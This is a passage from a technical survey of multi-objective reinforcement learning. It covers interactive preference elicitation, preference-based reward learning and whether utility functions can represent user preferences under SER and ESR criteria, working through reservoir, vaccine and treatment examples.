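| Car, balanced | 2.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Car, fast | 2.9 | 0 | none succeeded | 5 |
| Car, low fuel | 1.6 | 0 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Robot, balanced | 3.8 | 2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Robot, fast | 6.2 | 4 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Robot, low energy | 3.1 | 0 | 6.5 | 4 |

The averages appear to count each failed run as if it had finished at the step limit (5 million for the car and 7.5 million for the robot), so they understate the effect of failed runs. Guidance helped with three of the six targets and hurt with the other three. Zeng suggests that a broad search can reach a balanced policy from several directions, while a guided search avoids wasted training when the user strongly favours one objective. On the robot task, the guided search often got stuck, with the simulated user picking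 the same policy round after round.

The bounds may be part of the problem. Suppose a reservoir user with $w = 0.6$ has seen only A and D, and picks A. With $\delta = 0.5$, the bounds are 8.4 for irrigation and 0.5 for flood protection. B is this user's best policy, but it would fail the bounds because it offers only 8 on irrigation. Picking A shows that the user likes A's overall balance, but the algorithm treats each of A's values as a near-minimum.

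Zeng also compared the guided search with E-NAUTILUS, which asks the user questions about a finished solution set. Neither approach was consistently better. On the robot task, E-NAUTILUS generally led to policies that were better on both objectives for the simulated user with equal weights. Zeng concedes that non-interactive methods will usually do better on final quality or training time.

### Adjusting limits and targets

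A user may find it more natural to state limits than to pick a favourite. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* gives the example of radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A doctor wants the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour and won't accept less than 90%. The doctor also wants the bladder to receive less than 513 centigrays and won't accept 601 or more. The targets are soft bounds and the absolute limits are hard bounds.

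In each round, the system shows a few treatment plans and the doctor moves one bound. If full tumour coverage keeps pushing the bladder dose towards its limit, for example, the doctor might lower the coverage target. The system updates two estimates:

- **The bounds.** It treats the number the doctor enters as a noisy measurement of the bound they really want, so a single imprecise entry doesn't settle the matter.
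- **The weights.** It ranks the plans on display by how close they are to the moved bound, and shifts its estimate of the weights towards those that would produce this ranking.

The method then searches for plans that do well under many of the bounds and weights that are still plausible, and shows the doctor a small selection. A separate step searches outside the stated bounds for good plans the doctor may have overlooked.

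The ranking rule is a guess about what the doctor means. A doctor who tightens the bladder limit to 550 might well prefer a plan at 450 to one at 549, even though 549 is closer to the limit.

The researchers tested the method in simulations, on three real patients' cases, and in the user study with sliders described earlier, where participants chose images for magazine covers. Their main score divides the utility of the best option shown by that of the best option available. Like the usual scores for solution sets, it assumes that the user recognises the best option when they see it. The method comes from general optimisation, so these tests don't show how well it would work while a reinforcement learning agent is still training.

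### Learning the objectives themselves

The methods so far require a way to measure each objective. But some objectives, such as a comfortable ride, are hard to write as a reward function. Preference-based multi-objective learning infers these rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask a teacher to compare two clips under stated weights. For a self-driving car, a question might be: "If speed counts for 0.5, lane position for 0.2 and avoiding collisions for 0.3, which clip is better?" The system learns a reward vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ that predicts the answers. If $\hat{\mathbf{R}}_0$ and $\hat{\mathbf{R}}_1$ are the learned total rewards of the two clips, the probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

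$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred} \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{R}}_1)}{\exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{R}}_0) + \exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{R}}_1)}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the weighted totals of two clips differ by 1, the teacher prefers the clip with the higher total 73% of the time. The system trains a preference-conditioned policy on the learned rewards while it continues to query the teacher.

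Mu and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher's answers are enough to recover the whole Pareto front. Their proof assumes that the teacher can compare any two clips under any weights and never gives contradictory answers. They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including battery storage and motorway driving, using a program as the teacher that calculated its answers from the true rewards. The method performed about as well as training directly on the true rewards on most tasks, and better on the motorway task. The program's answers contain no information beyond the true rewards, so any advantage must come from easier training or from chance.

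Real people would have trouble giving this much feedback. Each session requires 3,000 answers, because it covers 300 pairs of clips under each of 10 sets of weights.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns from several teachers who want different things. For example, one might want a robot to run fast and another might want it to save energy. It learns a separate reward model for each teacher and treats each teacher's satisfaction as an objective. It then trains six policies with different trade-offs between the teachers.

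In the main tests, programs acted as teachers on four simulated control tasks. On a hopping robot, *LEMUR* reached a hypervolume of 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for Mu and colleagues' method. On the other three tasks, the difference was within one standard deviation. In tests on a running robot, Adikari and colleagues asked each teacher 3,900 questions by default, but 260 were enough for adequate policies.

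The researchers also ran a small trial with themselves as the teachers. Each answered 200 questions about short videos in less than 30 minutes. One set of answers produced long, bounding strides, the other produced a low, crouched gait, and training on both produced a policy the researchers judged to be a balance between the two. At the same pace, 3,900 questions could take almost ten hours.

Neither method chooses the final trade-off. Mu and colleagues' network needs weights as input, and *LEMUR* leaves each stakeholder to pick from the six policies. Adikari and colleagues score each teacher using whichever of those policies is best for that teacher, so their results again leave out selection loss.

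### What comparisons can reveal about hidden objectives

Mu and colleagues' questions are hard to answer because they state weights, so it would be useful to ask questions without weights. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* studies what a system can learn by showing an expert two runs. The expert can answer that one run is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some way.

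Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the difference between the two runs, with one entry for each of $d$ hidden objectives. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Second is better | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt{d}\ \text{std}(\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \beta$ |

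Here $\text{std}$ is the standard deviation of the entries, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the expert's habits. If we treat reservoir policies A and D as runs, their difference is (8, −8). The entries sum to zero but are far apart, so the expert would probably answer "incomparable".

The expert's answers therefore depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. If two sets of objectives have the same sums and spreads, the expert gives the same answers for both, no matter how many questions are asked.

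Suppose a system replaces each objective's value with twice the average of all the objectives minus that value. This leaves every sum and spread unchanged. With two objectives it swaps the values, so (8, 5) becomes (5, 8), which can be fixed by relabelling the objectives. With three objectives it can change the meaning completely. For example, a difference of (3, 0, 0) between two runs becomes (−1, 2, 2), so the first run goes from being at least as good on every objective to being worse on one and better on two. No number of these comparisons can show which version is true, and with three or more objectives there are infinitely many such alternatives.

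Even with two objectives, researchers can't tell from the answers how strongly the objectives conflict, because the spread always appears multiplied by the unknown $\gamma$. Suppose they set $\gamma$ too high, so that the learned values lie only 30% as far from their average as the true values do from theirs. The reservoir policies would then appear as follows:

| Policy | True values | Learned values |
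|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | (6.85, 4.15) |
| B | (8, 5) | (6.95, 6.05) |
| D | (2, 9) | (4.45, 6.55) |

A now appears worse than B on both objectives, so the system would discard it. A user who enters their true weight of 0.2 gets B instead of D and loses 2.0 in utility.

Even so, the comparisons always identify the sum of the objectives, so the system can find the best policy for equal weights. With two objectives, if $\gamma$ isn't set too low, the policies it finds by varying the weights are optimal for some true weights, but it may miss other such policies. The guarantees weaken with three objectives, and the researchers describe them as vacuous for more than three. These results apply to one model of how experts answer. The researchers suspect that any method with the same four answers has a similar limit, but they haven't proved it.

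Stating the weights removes the ambiguity because the system can then isolate each objective. If only the first objective counts, the expert prefers the first run when the difference between them is (3, 0, 0) and the second run when it is (−1, 2, 2). With answers to enough questions under different weights, the system can work out every objective. However, the expert must put numbers on the objectives and combine them, which is the kind of judgement that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

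A simpler option is to ask about one objective at a time. The question "Which run was safer?" puts a weight of 1 on safety and 0 on everything else. Mu and colleagues prove that such questions are enough to identify the Pareto front, including policies like C that no weighted sum selects. But the answers don't show how much safety the user would give up for speed, so the system still needs to learn that trade-off separately.

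The ambiguity doesn't arise when the objectives are known and only the weights are missing, as in the reservoir example. It also matters less if one person always judges by the same overall utility, because the system can learn that utility directly without separating its parts.

### Choosing which questions are worth asking

When every objective needs its own labels, the number of possible questions grows quickly. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study this problem for language models in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. The system chooses a pair of responses and an objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and an annotator judges which response is better on that objective.

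The system scores each possible question by multiplying two numbers. The first is the gap between the language model's current preference and the system's prediction of the annotator's answer. The second measures how much the resulting change to the language model would differ from the changes that earlier labels for the same objective have already produced. Suppose the language model favours the first response with probability 0.8, and the predicted probability that the annotator will agree is 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.5, so the system is more likely to ask about harmlessness.

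In each of six rounds, the method chose 300 labels to request for 3,000 pairs of responses. With five objectives, that is 2% of the possible labels. An oracle supplied the labels in place of human annotators. The method had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of three language models and three datasets, but some leads were tiny. With the largest language model, it scored 10.72 on a dataset with two objectives, compared with 9.37 when labels were chosen at random. On a dataset with five objectives, the scores were 69.55 and 69.46, a difference smaller than the standard deviation.

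The savings come from choosing better training data. The system does not learn how a particular user would trade off the objectives. Vu and colleagues weight all the objectives equally when they train the language model.

### Who answered the questions

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated answers.

| Study | Who answered | What settles the final trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Simulated users | The user's choices during and after training |
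| *Soft and Hard Bounds* | Simulated users, and people choosing images | The user's bounds and final choice |
| Mu and colleagues | A program using the true rewards | Weights that someone enters |
| Adikari and colleagues | Programs, and the researchers in a small trial | Each stakeholder's choice from six policies |
| Vu and colleagues | An oracle | Equal weights |

Zeng's simulated users also kept the same preferences, although one of the main arguments for interactive methods is that people learn what they want as they see what is possible. A real user might notice that the search was stuck and pick something else, so these tests may also understate the value of interaction.

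### When the first policies are poor

Early in training, every video may show a robot falling over, and preferences between different ways of falling are little help in learning how the user wants it to run. Zeng avoids asking questions during the warm-up period for this reason. Adikari and colleagues first train the agent to seek out unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. Without this step, the running robot improved faster at first but ended up with lower returns.

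Poor policies are less of a problem if the value vectors are known and the user's utility function is linear. Suppose two half-trained reservoir policies are worth (3, 1) and (1, 4). A user who prefers the first must put a weight of at least 0.6 on irrigation, and this remains true when the policies improve. But the user who judges by the lower value would be indifferent, since that value is 1 for both policies, and the system would not learn from the answer that this user wants something like C.

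Acting on preferences too early can also slow down training. In Zeng's car task, an agent that learns to save fuel before it can climb the hill may take so long to reach the top that it uses more fuel overall.

### When an answer is wrong

A wrong answer during training, unlike one about a finished set, can prevent the system from ever finding the user's best policy. Suppose the system has trained only B and D, and a user with a weight of 0.9 on irrigation clicks on D by accident. The system infers that their weight is at most 0.4 and never trains A. Even if the user later notices the mistake and switches to B, they get 1.4 less utility than A would have given them, and more questions about B and D can't recover that difference.

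Several of the methods reduce this risk. The Bradley–Terry model allows for occasional mistakes instead of ruling out weights after one answer, and *LEMUR* still performed reasonably well when up to 15% of the answers were randomly reversed. People's mistakes may be less random, for example if they consistently overlook a rare danger in short clips. Zeng lets users return to older policies outside the current bounds, and suggests loosening the bounds when progress stalls. The soft-and-hard-bounds method's check for overlooked options serves a similar purpose.

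### When the user changes their mind

A policy trained for one set of weights may be useless once the user's priorities change. With Mu and colleagues' preference-conditioned policy, the user only has to enter new weights. For example, the operator of an energy storage system could put more weight on cost when electricity is expensive and more on the life of the equipment at other times. *PCHC* (2026) takes the same approach to controlling humanoid robots. Its training keeps rewards for essential task requirements separate from the objectives the user can reweight, so the robot should still do its job whatever weights the user enters.

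This flexibility reduces the savings that motivated the guided search. To respond well to any weights, the network has to be trained on weights from the whole range, including many that the user will never want. A system could train only around the user's current preferences and keep its older policies as a fallback, but a large change of mind or a new objective would still require more training.

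## Whether a utility function can stand for the user's preferences

Entering new weights after a change of mind helps only if some utility function describes what the user now wants. Nearly all the methods so far assume that such a function exists. The usual definition of a solution set also assumes that every such function has a best policy. Rodriguez-Soto shows that both assumptions can fail.

### Preferences that no utility function represents

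A utility function represents a user's preferences if it gives one policy a higher number than another exactly when the user prefers the first. Suppose a user choosing a policy for a reservoir always picks the one that better protects the town from floods, and considers irrigation only to break a tie. This is called a lexicographic preference because a dictionary orders words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

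With the four reservoir policies, this user causes no difficulty. Their order is D, C, B, A, and a weighted sum with a weight of 0.3 on irrigation gives the same order. The trouble starts when the options form a continuum. Rodriguez-Soto's example has one decision and three actions, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The agent may choose at random, and the first objective has priority. A weight of 0.9 on that objective ranks the three actions correctly. But the user also prefers the mixture worth (0.6, 0.4) to the one worth (0.59, 1), which takes a weight above 0.98, and closer pairs push the weight towards 1. At exactly 1, the function ignores the second objective and can't rank (1, 1) above (1, 0). (The pair printed in the paper, (1, 0) and (0.999, 0.001), doesn't show this, because a weight of 0.9 already ranks it correctly.)

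Non-linear functions fail too. Rodriguez-Soto cites earlier proofs by Debreu and by Skalse and Abate, and a counting argument shows why:

1. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, some policy is worth $(p, 1)$ and another is worth $(p, 1-p)$. The user prefers the first, so a representing function must leave a gap between their two utilities.
2. The gaps for different values of $p$ can't overlap, because the user always prefers the larger $p$.
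3. Every gap contains a fraction, so each $p$ would need a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

If a user can rank a finite list of policies, a utility function can always represent that ranking, because the policies can be numbered in order of preference. But a function that fits the list may rank new policies wrongly. For example, if engineers add a policy worth (10, 8.9), the weighted sum above scores it at 9.23 and D at 6.9, but the safety-first user still prefers D.

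Even on a short list, a utility function cannot represent cyclic preferences, like the circular majorities in the Nile vote. If a user prefers policy A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The $N-1$ method would still return a winner, but the winner would depend on which two policies it compared first.

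A utility function also can't represent a preference with gaps, such as when a user can't say whether A or D is better. It could only assign them equal utility, and then a slightly improved A, worth (10.1, 1), would have to beat D. But a user torn between farmers and townspeople may still be unable to choose after this improvement.

### A utility function with no best policy

Rodriguez-Soto's example of a missing best policy also has a single decision. One action is worth (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and the user's utility function is

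$$u(x, y) = \frac{x}{2} + y + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This user cares more about the second objective but doesn't want the first neglected entirely. The function is strictly increasing, which is the assumption behind the Pareto front. A policy that takes the first action with probability $p$ has the value vector $(p, 1-p)$, so under SER its utility is $2 - p/2$ when $p$ is positive and 1 when $p$ is zero.

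| Probability of the first action | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 1.995 | 1 |

Halving $p$ always raises the utility, but the utility drops by a full unit when $p$ reaches zero. The utility can get arbitrarily close to 2 without reaching it, so there is no best policy for a coverage set to contain.

This problem does little practical harm if someone notices it. Choosing a probability of 0.01 loses at most 0.005 in utility, and changing "more than zero" to "at least 0.01" in the utility function makes the policy with that probability the best. But an algorithm that keeps improving the policy and then rounds a tiny probability down to zero would lose almost half the utility.

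Banning random choice solves this example because only two policies remain, but it doesn't work in general. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, judged under ESR, at every step, forever, the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. The user adds up the two totals but gives a negative score to any run in which one of them is zero. The agent therefore has to take the small reward once, and it does better the longer it waits, but its score is negative if it waits forever. The run is worth about 112 if the agent takes the small reward at the first step, 1,011 at the second and 1,101 at the third.

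### When a best policy exists

Rodriguez-Soto gives conditions that rule out such cases when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

| What the user needs | Sufficient under SER | Sufficient under ESR |
|---|---|---|
| A best policy from a given starting state | A continuous utility function | A continuous utility function, plus an unproven assumption |
| One policy that is best from every state | A strictly increasing function of a weighted sum | A weighted sum |

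Under SER, a utility function always has a best policy if it is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. This is because the value vectors of all policies, including random ones, form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches its maximum on such a set. The guarantee covers weighted sums, the smooth Tchebycheff function and the user who judges a policy by its lower value. It doesn't cover utility functions with hard thresholds, although many of them still have a best policy.

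The unproven assumption for ESR is that some stationary policy can produce every total return that any policy can produce. Rodriguez-Soto concludes from this that a stationary policy is among the best, but that conclusion is too strong. Suppose a problem has a single state, two actions with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a discount factor of 0.9, and the user judges each run by the lower of its two totals. Alternating between the actions gives totals of (5.26, 4.74) every time, so the utility is 4.74. A stationary policy can't alternate. The best one tosses a fair coin at each step. It can produce any sequence of actions, so the assumption holds, but because its totals vary from run to run, its expected utility is only about 4.1.

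A best policy still exists in the example, but it may need memory. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) discusses a test problem with the same feature. An agent goes either to a river to catch fish or to the woods to collect firewood, and cooking one fish takes two pieces of wood. The utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, so whether the agent should go fishing depends on what it already has.

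### Matching only the user's favourites

Choosing a policy only requires knowing which ones the user likes best. Rodriguez-Soto therefore defines a quasi-representative utility function, which has exactly the same best policies as the user's preferences but may rank the others differently. In the lexicographic example, $u(x, y) = 10x + y$ qualifies because it ranks (1, 1) first, as the user does.

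Rodriguez-Soto's theorem states that a utility function identifying the user's favourite policies exists whenever the user can compare any two options, has no cycles in their preferences, and has at least one favourite policy in every state considered. This includes users with lexicographic preferences. However, the proof builds the function by assigning positive numbers to the favourites and zero to everything else, so anyone who could write it down would already know which policy to run. The function also doesn't help find a second-best policy or measure regret.

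Under ESR, the theorem also fails for some users who value randomness itself. Suppose two villages need water, there is enough for only one, and the minister would rather draw lots than choose either village. The minister can compare all the options consistently and has a clear favourite. But the expected utility of a lottery is a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it can't exceed both of them, and no utility function can make the lottery the only best choice. Under SER, a utility function can represent this preference, because it is applied to the lottery's average outcome, (0.5, 0.5), and a user who judges by the lower value prefers that to (1, 0) or (0, 1).

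The safest practical case is a finite list of policies and a user who can rank them consistently. There is then a best policy and a utility function that matches the user's ranking. Continuous utility functions under SER are also safe, with or without random choice. Whether a weighted sum fits real people's preferences is a separate question, and the heart-transplant study gave only weak evidence on it.

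### When an average hides what the user gets

Even a user with a well-behaved utility function may be choosing a policy based on the wrong information. Hayes gives the example of a power station with a limit on its carbon emissions. The station, policies and objectives are the same whether the limit is annual or daily, but the appropriate criterion differs. If the limit is annual, low-emission days can offset high-emission ones, so the average matters and SER is appropriate. If the limit is daily, each day must meet it separately, so ESR is appropriate.

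The distinction decides whether mixing policies works. Suppose the reservoir operator runs B with probability 0.7 and D with probability 0.3. The average is

$$0.7\,(8, 5) + 0.3\,(2, 9) = (6.2,\ 6.2).$$

Under SER, a user who judges by the lower value gives this mixture 6.2, which beats C's 5.5. Now suppose that each policy's outcome is fixed and the user judges every run separately. They get 5 when the operator runs B and 2 when the operator runs D, so the mixture is worth

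$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.1,$$

and C is clearly better. Under ESR, a mixture is never worth more than its best member. Random mixtures of a convex coverage set therefore serve users with non-linear functions only under SER, and only where random choice is acceptable. Running B in seven years out of ten and D in the other three would give the same long-run average without drawing lots, but a farmer who needs a harvest every year would still have three bad ones.

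The outcomes of a single policy can also vary, in which case the Pareto front may leave out the right choice. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, describe a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. Treatment 1 gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). Treatment 2 always gives (0.45, 0.45). Treatment 1 Pareto-dominates on average, so a Pareto front of average outcomes would leave out treatment 2. But this patient prefers treatment 2, because its utility is 0.2025, while both outcomes of treatment 1 have a utility of zero.

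### Comparing whole distributions

The remedy is to keep every possible outcome and its probability instead of only the average. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare policies by the probability that a run does no better than some target $\mathbf{v}$ in any objective:

$$F_{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) = P(G_1^{\pi} \leq v_1,\ \dots,\ G_d^{\pi} \leq v_d).$$

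A policy $\pi$ ESR-dominates $\pi'$ if this probability is never higher and sometimes lower:

$$\forall \mathbf{v}:\ F_{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) \leq F_{\pi'}(\mathbf{v}) \quad \wedge \quad \exists \mathbf{v}:\ F_{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) < F_{\pi'}(\mathbf{v}).$$

The ESR set contains every policy that no other policy ESR-dominates.

They tested the idea on an invented choice between five vaccines, rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. The ESR set contains two of them:

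| Vaccine | Possible outcomes (safety, effectiveness) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) 5%, (2, 1) 5%, (3, 2) 10%, (4, 2) 80% | (3.7, 1.85) |
| 3 | (1, 0) 10%, (1, 3) 10%, (3, 4) 20%, (5, 4) 60% | (3.8, 3.5) |

Vaccine 3 is better than vaccine 1 on both averages, so vaccine 1 would not be on a Pareto front based on those averages. But vaccine 3 has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, and vaccine 1's rating never falls below 2. A patient who refuses any risk of a rating below 2 needs vaccine 1.

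The algorithm counted how often each vaccine produced each outcome and added a bonus for trying less-tested ones. It recovered the correct set after about 120,000 trials. In a second test with five abstract options, it recovered a set of two options after about 100,000 trials, while the Pareto front contains only one. Both tests stopped before the selection phase, so no user chose from either set.

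### Which users the distributional sets serve

Hayes and colleagues present ESR dominance as valid for every increasing utility function, but their theorem has a further condition. With two objectives, it requires

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2} \leq 0,$$

so extra irrigation must not become more valuable when flood protection is already high. The user who judges by the lower value is the opposite kind of person, because irrigation is worth nothing extra to them until flood protection catches up.

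Suppose policy X yields (11, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and policy Y yields (0, 0) or (10, 10), also with equal probability. X ESR-dominates Y, mainly because Y has a 50% chance of yielding 0 on both objectives. But for a user whose utility is the lower of the two values, X is always worth 0 and Y is worth 5 on average. The ESR set would therefore exclude Y, the policy this user prefers.

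Hayes and colleagues also give a second test, which compares the chances of exceeding a target rather than of falling short of it, and they treat the two tests as interchangeable. The tests are equivalent with one objective but can disagree with two. In this example, Y has a 50% chance of exceeding 5 on both objectives and X has none, so X doesn't dominate Y on the second test. The second test is the right one for the user whose utility is the lower of the two values, because that utility exceeds 5 exactly when both values do.

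Röpke and colleagues build two more sets on the same idea:

- **The distributional undominated set (DUS)** drops a policy only if another one has an equal or lower $F$ everywhere and is also strictly better on at least one objective taken alone. It always contains the whole Pareto front.
- **The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS)** also drops policies that a random mixture of others dominates in this way. It is never larger than the DUS, but may leave out part of the Pareto front.

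The CDUS uses mixtures of policies only to eliminate other policies. Under ESR, a user who prefers a mixture to some policy must also prefer at least one of the mixture's members to that policy. Nobody therefore has to choose a policy at random, and the CDUS can be used even for a patient who would never accept that.

As before, the guarantee covers only users whom Röpke and colleagues call multivariate risk-averse, a condition they state explicitly. This excludes the lower-value user, since X eliminates Y under their rule too. It also excludes the patient in their example, because the product of two scores has a positive cross-derivative. Their sets do keep treatment 2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they always will.

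### What the user has to compare

Röpke and colleagues computed these sets for randomly generated problems with two objectives, using five problems of each size.

| Problem | Average size of DUS | Share in CDUS | Share on Pareto front | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 1 minute |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
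| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 17 hours |

The sizes are approximate because the algorithm rounded the distributions and merged similar ones to keep its working sets small. Even with this merging, the CDUS still held roughly 340 policies on the largest problems, compared with about 22 on the Pareto front. These problems are much smaller than the Nile problem, with its 240 monthly decisions, although Röpke and colleagues expect real problems to have more structure than random ones.

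Each item on the list is also harder to read. A reservoir policy is now described by a table of possible pairs of numbers and their probabilities, instead of a single pair. With two objectives, a heat map can show one policy, which is how Hayes and colleagues present their results. The Nile problem has four objectives, so each policy would need several such maps, and separate charts for each objective would not show whether droughts and floods tend to occur in the same run.

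If the utility function is known, none of this matters to the user, because a program can apply the function to every outcome and average the results. Learning the function, however, requires different questions from those that suit SER. Suppose one user's utility is the lower of the two values and another's is the square of the lower value. They rank all certain outcomes identically, so comparisons of fixed value vectors would never distinguish them. But they would choose differently between C, which is certain to give 5.5, and a gamble whose lower value is 9 or 1 with equal probability. The first user's expected utility is 5 for the gamble and 5.5 for C, so that user takes C. The second user's is 41 for the gamble and about 30 for C, so that user gambles. Learning the function under ESR therefore requires questions about risky options, which are harder to judge.

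### Preferences that change

All of this assumes that the user's preferences are fixed. Two scenarios in Hayes and colleagues' practical guide, "dynamic utility function" and "review and adjust", allow a switch to another policy when preferences change.

Switching policies can be expensive. When a government changes its plan for buying military equipment, it may have to pay to close one production line and open another, retrain its personnel, and operate with an unbalanced force in the meantime. The guide describes these effects and the need for methods that perform well during the changeover, but a policy's value vector doesn't include them. The vector also measures the policy's value from the start of a run, so if the reservoir is nearly empty in August, switching from B to D then won't achieve D's (2, 9).

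A user can appear to change their mind while their utility function stays the same. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, every run begins with a reward of (1, 0), followed by a choice between (0, 6) and (4, 4). The user's utility is $x^2 + y^2$. At the start, the totals are (1, 6) and (5, 4), worth 37 and 41, so the user plans to take (4, 4). After the first reward, a user who considers only future rewards compares 36 with 32 and prefers (0, 6), while one who also counts the first reward keeps to the original plan. A system that consults the user during a run therefore has to make clear whether to count rewards already received, unless the utility function is a weighted sum, in which case the choice is the same either way.

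Real changes in preference are harder to handle, because the elicitation methods treat all the answers as evidence about one function. Suppose a reservoir user prefers D to B after a spring flood, which implies a weight on irrigation of at most 0.4. In a summer drought, they prefer A to B, which implies a weight of at least 2/3. No weight fits both answers, so a method that treats every answer as correct would rule out all of them. Under the noise model that Zintgraf and colleagues use, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a uniform prior over the weights, the most likely weight is about 0.45. At that weight, the method would recommend B, which the user rejected both times.

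Giving old answers less influence would help if the user's preferences change over time, but would waste good evidence if they don't. Repeating questions could reveal a change, but would make more work for the user. Neither scenario in the guide models how quickly preferences change, or which answers to keep when they do.

The hardest case is a user who works out what they want while answering questions. Selection loss depends on the user's utility function, which may not exist before the questions are asked. Suppose the user comes to value safety and accepts D if the questions start with floods, but comes to value irrigation and accepts A if they start with harvests. Both conversations have zero regret under the preferences the user ends up with, so regret can't show which was better for the user. Amsterdam's traffic experts agreed on a setting when they ranked the options and disagreed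 when they compared pairs. A model with one fixed utility function for each expert has to attribute at least one of those choices to error or indifference, even if the expert meant it at the time.
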